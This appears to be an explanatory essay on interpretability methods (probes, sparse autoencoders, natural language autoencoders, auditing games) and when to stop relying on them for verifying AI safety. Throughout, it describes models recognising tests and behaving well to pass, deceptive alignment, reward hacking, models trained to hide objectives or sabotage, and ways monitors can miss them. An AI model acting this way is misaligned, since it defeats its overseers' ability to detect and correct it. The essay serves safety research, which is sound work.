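# When to declare interpretability-based verification of AI failed, given uncertain timelines

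## What interpretability was meant to verify, and why the question has a deadline

Interpretability research explains or predicts an AI model's behaviour from its weights and internal activity. Some plans for handling advanced AI would use it to establish that a model has no dangerous hidden aims, so that people have grounds for trusting the model with serious work. This is called interpretability-based verification, and nobody can do it yet for a leading model. Companies and funders whose plans depend on it have to decide how long to keep counting on it, and they do not know when the first dangerous systems will arrive.

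### What is inside a model, and why testing the outside falls short

A language model such as Claude or GPT is a neural network, made of simple units (neurons) joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. Training adjusts the weights until the network's output scores well, and after that they stay fixed. Activations are the values the neurons take while the network processes a piece of text, so they change with every word. According to a 2026 guide for lay readers on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a modern model has millions of neurons and trillions of connections. A developer can look up every weight and activation without knowing what they mean. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

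Testing only how a model behaves has two weaknesses. First, nobody can put a model in every situation it might meet, so, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* concedes, developers rely on a limited set of tests and observations and hope that the results carry over. Second, a model may recognise the test. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, describes the best-known case. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had become much better at telling when it was in a test, and it picked the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic researchers subtracted from its activations a direction associated with recognising tests, misbehaviour rose to roughly 8%. That figure is imprecise because the correction was only partial and such interventions can have side effects of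 their own.

Later models show the same thing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns internal activity into text. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code, the tool's output showed signs of test awareness 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned a test. The figure was 26% on a standard coding benchmark and under 1% in real conversations. OpenAI looked only at what its models wrote. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that in one test, six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated in 57% to 83.7% of attempts, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions OpenAI analysed.

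Tests still have some value despite this, and the distortion does not always make the model look better. OpenAI found that models with a high rate of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test as a test) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use. These results suggest that tests can help rank models, but they are much less help in finding out whether a given model has hidden aims. The main worry there is deceptive alignment, in which a model with other aims behaves as its developers wish during training and testing. Suppose one model in ten is deceptively aligned, nine in ten of those recognise the test and pass it, and every harmless model passes. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is deceptively aligned from 10% to about 9%.

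Developers can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Like testing, this is a black-box method, since it uses only the model's output. It helps, sometimes a lot, but the written reasoning leaves things out. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment described by Exame, researchers gave models a hint about the answer to a question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. More text can also make checking less accurate. When the UK's AI Security Institute had one OpenAI model check another's records for violations, the checker missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full written reasoning. Nobody has explained that result, and it comes from a single simulation. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude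 models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If that trend continues, black-box methods will catch less as models improve, and the case for interpretability will get stronger.

### The tools

The simplest tool is the probe. To build one for cats, a researcher has the model process many texts about cats and averages the activations to get a direction in activation space. When later activations point in that direction, the model is probably representing cats. The same method works for concepts such as "this is a test" or "this is a lie". Probes need almost no extra compute because they reuse numbers the model already computes. But they find only the concepts researchers thought to look for, in the kinds of text those researchers thought to collect. Astral Codex Ten also notes that training a model against a probe can move the concept to another direction, where the probe no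 longer detects it.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for a model's concepts without naming them first. They had hoped that each neuron would stand for one thing, but found neurons that seemed to stand for several unrelated things. The leading explanation was that networks store concepts in combinations of neurons. For example, neurons 1 and 2 together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". An SAE is a second network that learns to separate this mixed activity into a long list of features, each of which should be understandable. SAEs have revealed features nobody was looking for, such as ones that track whether a model has learned facts about a person or place. But they leave part of the activity unexplained, and many features turned out to be vaguer than their labels suggested.

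Circuit analysis goes beyond what a model represents and traces how it gets from input to output. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it got all of them right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Tracing the computation, they found that features for detecting harm interacted with a feature for refusal, which kept the relevant parts of the network from attending to the correct option. Turning down that one refusal feature brought accuracy back up to 93%. This last step is an example of steering, which means adding or subtracting a direction in the activations while the model runs and watching how its behaviour changes. Steering is useful in its own right, as with Sonnet 4.5, and researchers also use it to check that a mechanism they have traced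 causes the behaviour.

The newest family of tools translates a model's activations into words. In a natural language autoencoder, one copy of the model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Both copies are trained to bring the rebuilt activation closer to the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that nothing in this training directly rewards faithful descriptions. The descriptions become more informative during training, but they sometimes include details that were never in the text the model was processing. A reader can catch those errors by checking the text, but invented claims about the model's reasoning are far harder to catch, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes in the output and tries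 to confirm them by other means. The tool also takes too much compute to run on every word of a long session. The Jacobian lens, a related tool that needs less compute, reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes an improved version that needs only a single linear map at each layer.

### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

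People use these tools for two different goals. One is ambitious interpretability, the attempt to understand a network's mechanisms fully, or nearly so. This would help with verification because someone who understood every mechanism in a model could tell whether any of them served a hidden aim. Hyperdimensional's October 2026 essay *The Beauty of Something Grown* says that success would let developers turn down a model's tendency to deceive, explain any strange act exactly, and run something like a near-perfect brain scan on models in use. It also says that the field is very far from this.

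Pragmatic interpretability uses a model's internals for specific safety tasks and accepts partial understanding. The standard example is the Sonnet 4.5 episode, in which researchers had a very incomplete picture of the model's workings and subtracted a direction derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved to this approach, and Anthropic's has made a similar shift.

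The ambitious goal still has defenders, and *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) gave them new material. In it, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its early evidence. Most neurons in modern models, Cammarata argues, have one main function and some related ones, so researchers can study the network directly without first using an SAE to untangle it. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Some readers declared interpretability all but solved, while a number of specialists called the work fine. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi called it an important update but saw no sign that interpretability will soon be solved. That seems right for verification, because knowing what each neuron responds to is a big step but doesn't explain how billions of such responses combine into something one could call an aim. *The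 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that nobody can inspect a system's goals directly, and lists even a concrete definition of "goal" as future work.

### Verifying, monitoring, investigating

Discussions of whether interpretability "works" often run together three uses that make very different demands on it.

Verification has to support the claim that the check has missed no dangerous aim anywhere in the model, in any situation the model may meet. Monitoring means watching a model at work and flagging suspicious activity. A monitor can miss some cases and still be worth having, especially if it is cheap to run and other safeguards stand behind it. Investigation starts from something that has already happened. For instance, a model has put a security hole into monitoring code, and people need to know whether it was scheming or confused. In its companion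 post on how interpretability can help, Google DeepMind's team describes its aim as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". The team considers interpretability good at qualitative insight but weak at being complete or precise, and it chose goals that can be met despite those weaknesses.

Most of the current demand is for monitoring and investigation. Lindsey cites the need to explain real incidents, including cyber exploits against people and systems, and to catch misbehaviour as it happens. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that when OpenAI let in four outside assessors in November 2026, Goodfire's main task was to monitor and debug training runs.

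In 2024 Anthropic published hypothetical sketches of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use in a given setting. One sketch, by Roger Grosse, shows how interpretability might be used for verification. The developer breaks the model's activity into features, using an SAE or a similar method, and identifies "features of high concern", such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan. The developer then monitors those features while the model is in use. If they activate more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.

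Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, another interpretability researcher, asked how anyone would find these features. By design they almost never fire on ordinary text, and the automatic methods for labelling a feature need examples of it firing. Researchers could instead trace bad outcomes back to the features behind them, but only if they had examples of such outcomes. SAEs also leave part of a model's activity unexplained, and Google DeepMind sees no sign of that remainder going away. So if none of the monitored features fires, the model may be safe, or the dangerous feature may never have been identified.

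Grosse's sketch also shows that the uses overlap, since its argument for safety relies on monitoring. Results in monitoring and investigation are therefore evidence about verification, but failure is much stronger evidence than success. If researchers cannot explain one known bad act, with a definite hypothesis to test, they have little hope of showing that no bad aim exists anywhere.

### The decision and its deadline

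A developer or funder whose safety plan depends on verification can keep relying on interpretability, start work on alternatives alongside it, or switch. Switching means that the plan no longer depends on interpretability and that people and computing power move elsewhere. One alternative is control, which means limiting and monitoring what an AI system can do so that it stays safe even if it is misaligned. Another is non-agentic design, which means building systems that answer and predict without pursuing goals of their own. Interpretability tools can still be useful after a switch. For example, probes take little compute, so a control scheme can use them as a first layer of monitoring even if no one ever verifies a model.

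Google DeepMind says it cannot rule out the ambitious goals succeeding "with time and investment", and few people would dispute that. The choice is urgent because dangerous systems may come first, a worry that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expressed in the title of a 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*.

Two quantities turn the worry into a deadline. The date of need is the unknown date from which an undetected misaligned system could do catastrophic harm. The lead time is the time from starting serious work on a safety method to having it ready for use. The latest safe start for an alternative is the date of need minus the lead time. With invented numbers, a date of need in January 2031 and a lead time of three years, the timeline looks like this:

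| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | A developer reviews its plan |
| January 2028 | Last chance to start an alternative that will be ready in time |
| January 2031 | Date of need |

Suppose a developer expects to need a way to verify its AI systems by January 2031, and gives interpretability until January 2029 to prove itself. If interpretability disappoints, an alternative that takes three years to build won't be ready until January 2032, leaving a year in which systems capable of catastrophe have no adequate check on them. To avoid that gap, the developer would have to start on the alternative by January 2028, a year before the review. If the need instead arises in January 2029, the last chance to start was January 2026.

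Starting early also has drawbacks. People and computing power that go to control are not available for interpretability, and a developer that switches in 2027 may give up tools that would have been ready in 2030. Working on both avoids relying on one approach, but with a fixed budget both go more slowly, so the alternative takes longer to prepare and interpretability is less likely to be ready by the time it is needed.

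## What it would mean for interpretability to have failed

People who call interpretability a failure may mean that one method did not work, that the whole research programme is a dead end, or that interpretability cannot support the safety plans that rely on it. Each claim needs different evidence and calls for a different response. The decision to switch depends on the claim about safety plans, which can be true even while the methods work and the field is doing well.

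### Methods, programmes and plans

Researchers can find out fairly easily whether a method has failed by comparing it with another on the same task. For example, sparse autoencoders generally did no better than simpler methods on practical tasks such as lie detection, as Astral Codex Ten recounts. Researchers can then easily put the method aside and try another, such as natural language autoencoders or Cammarata's direct study of neurons.

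Showing that the whole programme has failed requires either a long run of failures across very different methods or an argument that no method could succeed. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) appeals to the track record, claiming that years of effort have given no insight into how AI behaves. That claim is too strong, because researchers have traced, for example, why Claude 3.5 Haiku got questions wrong when the user seemed malicious.

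*The limited upside of interpretability* (2022) argues that interpretability could fail in principle. Some systems are computationally irreducible, which means that the only way to find out what they will do is to run them. Astronomers can work out where the Earth will be in millions of years without simulating every step in between, but ecologists cannot do that for an ecosystem. If advanced AI is more like an ecosystem, studying its circuits won't yield reliable predictions. The essay cites the Human Brain Project as a cautionary example, a $1.6 billion effort that fell far short of an accurate model of a brain.

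One reader replied that nobody can predict the next move of the game-playing program AlphaZero without running it, but anyone who roughly knows how it works can predict that it will win. Whether a model is checking if it is still in a test environment might be a similarly coarse fact. This is a good reply because the essay's argument counts against detailed forecasts, which verification doesn't need.

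*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) answers several other objections to the programme. Biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and Potts argues that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are deterministic systems that people designed. Potts also lists cases where interpretability has improved AI, which sceptics say never happens. For example, the discovery of induction heads, parts of a network that continue repeated patterns, led to better state space models, an alternative to the usual design for language models.

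The programme therefore does not appear to have failed, and its stated aim is modest. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) hope for "greater assurance over AI system behavior". Assurance can increase gradually, and interpretability has already provided some.

A safety plan may need far more than that. The plan fails if interpretability cannot provide the required confidence by the required date, however good the research is. For example, a model is reward hacking when it gets a high score by cheating at its task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies the cheating, and probes that detect it in real time. The method works, but a developer could run the probes for a year without an alarm and still not know whether the model had some other aim.

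Reading every neuron might not rule out a hidden aim either. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks (Hindustan Times, *AI models may not be so opaque after all*). The number of combinations also grows with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Ruling out a hidden aim could therefore take more work even if single neurons become easier to read.

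### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

In May 2025 Nanda argued, in a personal capacity, that current lines of research will not produce a highly reliable way to find deception in superintelligent systems. He had once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to get one, because a deceptive model can write whatever its developers hope to read but should have much more trouble faking the computation that produces the writing. He still finds this argument compelling but incomplete. He objects that people recognise what behavioural tests can miss and then assume that interpretability has no equally serious problems.

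SAEs miss some of a model's activity and can mislead about the activity they do capture, because the exact strength of a feature may carry information that isn't in its label. Most of the best results in 2025 came from toy models or from language models that were already out of date.

Researchers also have no ground truth for what a model is thinking, so they judge their explanations by proxies, and an explanation can score well on a proxy while missing a lot. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites a Goodfire result that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. This is strong evidence that a few neurons account for most of the model's performance. But the 2.9% is an average, and a mechanism that acts once in a million words would barely change it, so the removed activations could include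 those behind a hidden aim.

It is harder still to prove that a model isn't deceptive. One clear example can show that it is, but to rule deception out, researchers have to be sure they haven't overlooked anything. Nanda asks whether they would need to understand 90% of the model, or 99%, or 99.99%. In principle, they could avoid the question by building a copy from only the parts they understand and using that instead, which would leave out any deceptive part in the remainder. Nanda doubts that anyone could do this in practice, and he worries about what might emerge from many small rules that each look harmless. Networks seem to have a tidy part and a long tail of messy special cases. He guesses that deception would be in the tidy part, but he isn't sure. A clever enough model might also learn to arrange its computation so that the known tools can't read it.

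In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview on the race to read AI minds, Nanda said he saw no realistic way to understand enough of a model to give the "robust guarantees" that some people want. Wiblin, the interviewer, summed up the field's most ambitious vision as "probably dead". Nanda later called the work in Cammarata's essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

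Nanda still wants people to work on interpretability and would use it as one layer of defence among several. Even a tool that is no more accurate than reading a model's written reasoning adds something if it makes different mistakes. The extra signal may be more useful now than in 2025. Lindsey cites an OpenAI finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

It is still unclear, though, how much the two methods' mistakes differ. If a hidden aim becomes active only in situations that no test includes, the model's answers during testing won't reveal it. The activations that researchers record during those tests may not reveal it either, so both methods could miss it for the same reason.

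Nanda doesn't expect black-box methods to become highly reliable against superintelligence either, so a developer that drops interpretability can't assume that something better is available. He also makes an exception for research done by AI, since he says he can't predict what the equivalent of thousands of years of expert work would turn up. In 2025 that was mostly speculation, but by October 2026 Cammarata was interpreting neurons with the help of AI tools, so the exception now deserves more weight.

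### What Potts and Gao answer

Potts defends interpretability against nearly every other criticism but concedes the most on safety, and in August 2025 had no safety success to cite. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes without tracing any circuits, and fixed it by changing the post-training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, studying the model's internals did not help anyone foresee the problem or fix it.

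Interpretability now has some successes in investigating models. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how natural language autoencoders helped diagnose worrying behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. But these successes do little to settle whether interpretability can be used for verification.

Potts also advises anyone whose livelihood depends on judging the risk from a particular model to rely on a massive amount of adversarial behavioural testing in the near term, and to invest seriously in interpretability for when those tests start to break down, which Potts thinks will certainly happen as the stakes rise. So although Potts is much more hopeful than Nanda about the research, neither would have based a safety plan on it in 2025. OpenAI's practice at the end of 2026 looks similar. It lists three ways of measuring alignment, none of which depends on reading the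 model's internals: fixed tests, observation of models during training and real use, and AI auditors that keep adjusting a situation to see whether a model will misbehave.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, makes a stronger claim for interpretability in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values. Each value gives a little information, but the overall picture can be badly misleading. A debugger lets the programmer look at everything, and often exposes several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects a full understanding of a network to help in the same way, above all when outward behaviour cannot distinguish between two hypotheses, such as whether or not a model is scheming.

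Gao's other reason is that advanced systems will probably look very different from today's, and people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working. This is an advantage over something like a probe, which might fail on the next model without warning. One reader of Gao's post added that relying on a simple internal signal creates pressure on models to hide it, and that a deep understanding might hold up better under that pressure.

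Another reader doubted that anyone could get the evidence Gao describes. To answer even one question about a model perfectly, a researcher has to show that no hidden structure anywhere in it overturns the answer, which again means proving an absence. Good approximate arguments are also hard to make. When researchers disable one component to see what it does, others sometimes compensate (this is called self-repair), so an important component can look unimportant.

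Gao acknowledges that every existing technique scores zero on the field's strictest measures of understanding, and that researchers have to use weaker ones to see any progress. Gao takes this as a reason to demand more rigour and keep working. That may well be right, but it doesn't help a developer that needs the evidence within a few years. Gao and Nanda could both be right, because Gao's claim is mostly about how valuable full understanding would be, and Nanda's is mostly about how likely anyone is to reach it.

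### Putting numbers on "reliable"

People in this disagreement often say "reliable" without giving a number. Nanda tentatively suggests that a highly reliable safeguard might have a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. The following example uses invented figures to show what different standards would mean for a developer.

Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and an interpretability-based check wrongly flags 5% of harmless models. Suppose also that the check's miss rate is 40%, meaning it passes 40% of misaligned models as safe. Of 1,000 such models, 200 are misaligned, and the check passes 80 of them. It also passes 760 of the 800 harmless models. So 80 of the 840 models that pass, or about 9.5%, are misaligned.

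In general, if p is the chance of misalignment before the check, m the miss rate and f the rate of false alarms, then the chance that a model is misaligned after a clean result is

pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

The middle column of the table shows the result of this formula for four miss rates. The last column shows how many misaligned test models the check would have to catch, with no misses, to show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below the figure in the first column.

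| Miss rate | Chance of misalignment after a clean result | Test cases needed, with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 9.5% | 6 |
| 10% | 2.6% | 29 |
| 1% | 0.3% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.03% | 2,995 |

If a model passes a check that misses 40% of misaligned models, the chance that it is misaligned falls from 20% to 9.5%. That is still too high to release a potentially catastrophic system, but the same check is quite useful when it raises an alarm. It flags 120 of the 200 misaligned models and only 40 of the 800 harmless ones, so a flagged model has a 75% chance of being misaligned. This example illustrates Nanda's position, which is more optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment than about learning much when it finds nothing.

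The result also depends on how likely misalignment was before the check. If that chance is 50% instead of 20%, a check with a 10% miss rate leaves a 9.5% chance of misalignment, the same as the much worse check left when starting from 20%. Developers who disagree about how likely misalignment is will therefore disagree about whether a given check is good enough, even if they agree about how well it works.

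A second check helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. If two checks each miss 40% of misaligned models, and their misses are independent, only 16% of misaligned models pass both. If each also has a 5% false alarm rate, again independently, a model that passes both has about a 4% chance of being misaligned. If the second check misses everything the first one missed, it adds almost nothing. So the value of interpretability as a second check depends on how much its mistakes overlap with those of behavioural tests, and researchers would have to measure that overlap on models they know to be misaligned.

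The need for such models is a serious obstacle. If a check's true miss rate is 1%, the chance that it catches n misaligned models in a row is 0.99 to the power of n, which falls below 5% once n reaches 299. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is under 1% therefore takes about 300 misaligned models if the check misses none, and 473 if it misses one. For a miss rate of 0.1%, which is one way to read Nanda's suggestion, it takes about 3,000 with no misses.

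These cases also have to be independent. Researchers may learn little more from 300 copies of one model, trained in slightly different ways to have the same flaw, than from a single copy. Nobody has 300 frontier models that became dangerously misaligned on their own.

### Planted flaws and real ones

Researchers make up for this by planting flaws. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another team tries to find it. In an automated version run by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, AI agents with natural language autoencoders did better than agents without them, and sometimes succeeded even when they couldn't see the data that had made the model misaligned. In January 2026 Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported a test of whether the company's usual pre-release checks would catch models trained to sabotage it. According to the post's title, these checks can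 catch "an overt saboteur".

The word "overt" matters because people worry most about covert saboteurs. More generally, researchers can plant only the flaws they think of. They usually plant them by giving a model extra training, which may leave a compact trace that is easy to find. A flaw that developed throughout training could be bound up with abilities the model uses all the time.

Real flaws may also be better hidden than planted ones. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that current training produces models that aim for high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If Christiano is right, a flaw left at the final check has already survived considerable pressure to remove it. Researchers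 can imitate this by training a model to hide its planted flaw, which might even make that flaw harder to find than a real one, but nobody knows how close the imitation comes.

A small difference between planted and real flaws can make the calculation badly wrong. Suppose the check misses 1% of planted flaws, and 70% of real flaws resemble them. The other 30% are of a kind that nobody thought to plant, and the check misses half of those. It then misses 15.7% of real flaws overall, and the chance of misalignment after a clean result is about 4%, not the 0.3% the developer believed. Testing more planted flaws of the same kind would not reveal the error.

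Results on flaws that arise on their own, such as Goodfire's results with probes for reward hacking, are stronger evidence than similar results on planted flaws. But researchers know about a natural flaw only because somebody noticed it, usually from the model's behaviour. The test set therefore leaves out flaws with no outward sign, which are the main reason for wanting verification. Test cases also go out of date. OpenAI warns that evidence which justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next, so a developer might have to collect its 300 cases again for each new model.

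Showing that a check is not good enough takes much less evidence. If the true miss rate were 1%, two or more misses in 20 cases would happen less than 2% of the time. A developer that saw two misses in its first 20 auditing games could therefore be fairly sure that its check misses more than 1% of planted flaws of that kind. It could be fairly sure of the same for real flaws if they are at least as hard to find as planted ones.

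## How progress in interpretability is measured and how fast it has been

Researchers don't have enough real misaligned models to measure how often interpretability tools miss them, which would be the ideal measure of progress toward verification. Instead, some score how accurately a tool reconstructs a model's activity, and others measure how much of a network has an understandable explanation. A growing number use proxy tasks, which stand in for the real safety goal and can be scored on today's models. Progress since 2023 has been fast by some of these measures and rather slow by others.

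### Reconstructing a model's activity

SAEs and natural language autoencoders both rebuild a model's activations from their own readable output. The rebuilt version always differs from the original, and researchers score the tool by the size of the difference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (mean squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (variance of the original activations).

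The score is the share of the variance in activations that the descriptions explain, so a score of 0.7 leaves 30% unexplained. A tool that always guessed the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The natural language autoencoders typically score 0.3 to 0.4 after initial practice at summarising text, and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. The score rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each gain of the same size multiplies the number of steps needed. If reaching 0.7 took ten times as many steps as reaching 0.6 (an invented figure), reaching 0.9 would take about a hundred times as many as reaching 0.7.

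Researchers can compute such a score automatically, on any model, without knowing anything about the model's aims. But nobody knows what score would be good enough, or what a given improvement is worth. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had this problem in 2024, when it spent much of the year on SAEs. The usual goal was to lower the reconstruction error at a given sparsity (a small number of features active at once). The team found designs that did this, and SAEs still worked on frontier models. Yet in the six months after Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), an early SAE study, the team felt it had learned little about whether SAEs could give a readable account of any activation, which was what it wanted to know.

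The team learned much more by trying to use SAEs. It had predicted that a probe built from a few SAE features would hold up better than an ordinary probe on data unlike its training examples, but this was mostly wrong. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, SAEs worked no better than the much simpler direction the researchers used.

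SAEs were more useful for discovery. They helped researchers notice that models plan ahead without writing the plan down, and helped them extract a hidden goal from a model. The team concluded that researchers who already know what they want to study should build a dataset for it instead of using SAEs.

Discovery matters for verification because nobody knows in advance what a dangerous aim will look like inside a model. But even if a tool sometimes finds something unexpected, we don't know how much it has missed. Reconstruction scores improved in 2024, but they didn't measure these strengths and weaknesses.

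Natural language autoencoders have the same problem. The one for Claude Opus 4.6 reconstructed activations less accurately than the ones for two smaller Claude models, yet it did best on four of five tests of whether the descriptions contained information the researchers knew was in the activations. The models differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence. On one of those tests, its accuracy rose only from 83% to 86% during training. The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat while reconstruction improved. In some early runs, which skipped the practice at summarising, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstruction score kept rising. Presumably the second copy of the model could still decode this text, even though people couldn't.

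### Counting the neurons people can explain

The most dramatic recent numbers come from the second yardstick. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons. A model then used each explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to various texts, and the explanation scored well if the predictions matched the real activations. By the project's most generous measure, about 5,200 neurons (1.7%) were interpretable. Anthropic got a similarly bleak result that year from a small one-layer model. Its rater gave the median neuron 0 points out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about what the neuron did.

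In October 2026 Cammarata reported far higher figures. He re-examined GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and, according to the Hindustan Times, now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a more recent open model, he estimates from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" do. A pole is one of the two directions, positive or negative, in which a neuron can respond. Another 7% or so of poles have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2 to 4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters but leaves the details to a companion paper.

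| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share counted as understood | 1.7% | about 70% | roughly 90% |
| Unit | neurons | neurons, in a sample of 500 | neuron poles |
| Standard | automatic score for an explanation | one main meaning | one main job, often with small related offshoots |

The 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable, as thezvi points out. The model, the unit, the tools and the standard all changed. The two GPT-2 XL figures are easier to compare because the network is the same, and a random sample of 500 has a margin of error of only about four percentage points. But in 2023 a neuron could fail because GPT-4 explained it badly, while a neuron can pass in 2026 even if no short explanation predicts its activations well. The rise therefore reflects both better tools and a different standard, and the published figures don't show how much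 is due to each. Researchers could find out by scoring the new explanations with the 2023 procedure.

The new standard also leaves a lot to judgement. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines of the period. He regards these weaker responses as offshoots of a single function. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". IBTimes UK reports that Nanda thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of its examples still look to him like neurons with unrelated meanings.

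Cammarata is cautious about the number because it depends on how many of a neuron's weak responses one counts, and on whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing or two. He cut it from a draft, then put it back because early readers felt lost without a figure. In the sets he has examined more closely, about 97% of neurons are something other than an arbitrary mixture, but those samples are small.

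Cammarata's best-controlled evidence concerns InceptionV1, an early image model. When researchers first studied it, they could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements in network design, keeping the size and training data the same, and now finds 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and the smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts (one had a single neuron for cars in general, while a larger one had several for particular kinds of car). This is good evidence that a network's design affects how readable it is, but weaker evidence about language models, and it still relies on Cammarata's own judgment of what counts as easy.

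His employer, Goodfire, sells interpretability tools, so it gains if people believe that networks are readable. Investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026. Its financial interest doesn't make the findings wrong, but it is a reason to want outside replication, and the companion paper had not appeared when the essay came out. In November 2026 Neuronpedia (2026), a public platform for exploring model internals, announced a collection that outsiders can work with, containing 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations from its community.

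Even if the 90% figure holds up, the 3% of neurons that nobody understands would come to 60,000 in a model with two million. The other 97% would not be fully understood either. In its summary of the 2023 work by Leike, Wu and colleagues, OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring explanation only describes a correlation and could fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text. A neuron that has one clear function in a researcher's sample might do something else in the rare situation where a hidden aim becomes active. A high count of understood neurons also would not settle Nanda's worry about what neurons do in combination.

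Cammarata partly answers this by comparing a network to a crossword. Each solved clue constrains the ones around it, so understanding the whole network might be easier than understanding only the parts relevant to safety. If he is right, progress will speed up as researchers understand more of the network, and the pace since 2023 is a poor guide to the next three years. He also suggests that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls that claim highly speculative.

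### Playing the same auditing game three times

Auditing games come closer to what verification requires, because investigators must find something the model is hiding. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known one in 2025. The target is a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that was trained in two further stages. In the first, the training text included invented documents about an Oxford study listing 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models (the programs that score a model's answers during training). Some were harmless, such as favouring recipes with chocolate, and others were not, such as disfavouring advice to see a doctor. In the second stage, the model learned to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so. Investigators win by identifying the objective behind the odd behaviours, which is to do whatever the model predicts a reward model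 will score highly.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams in the original game succeeded. But people can play only once, because they then know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) introduced AI agents that can play as often as researchers like. A single agent won 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agents, so these results may not carry over to other models.

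The third round came in May 2026 with natural language autoencoders. Anthropic reports that an AI auditor using them, without access to the target's training data, found the hidden motive between 12% and 15% of the time. Without the autoencoders, it found the motive less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

| Date | Investigator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Four human teams | Three teams won |
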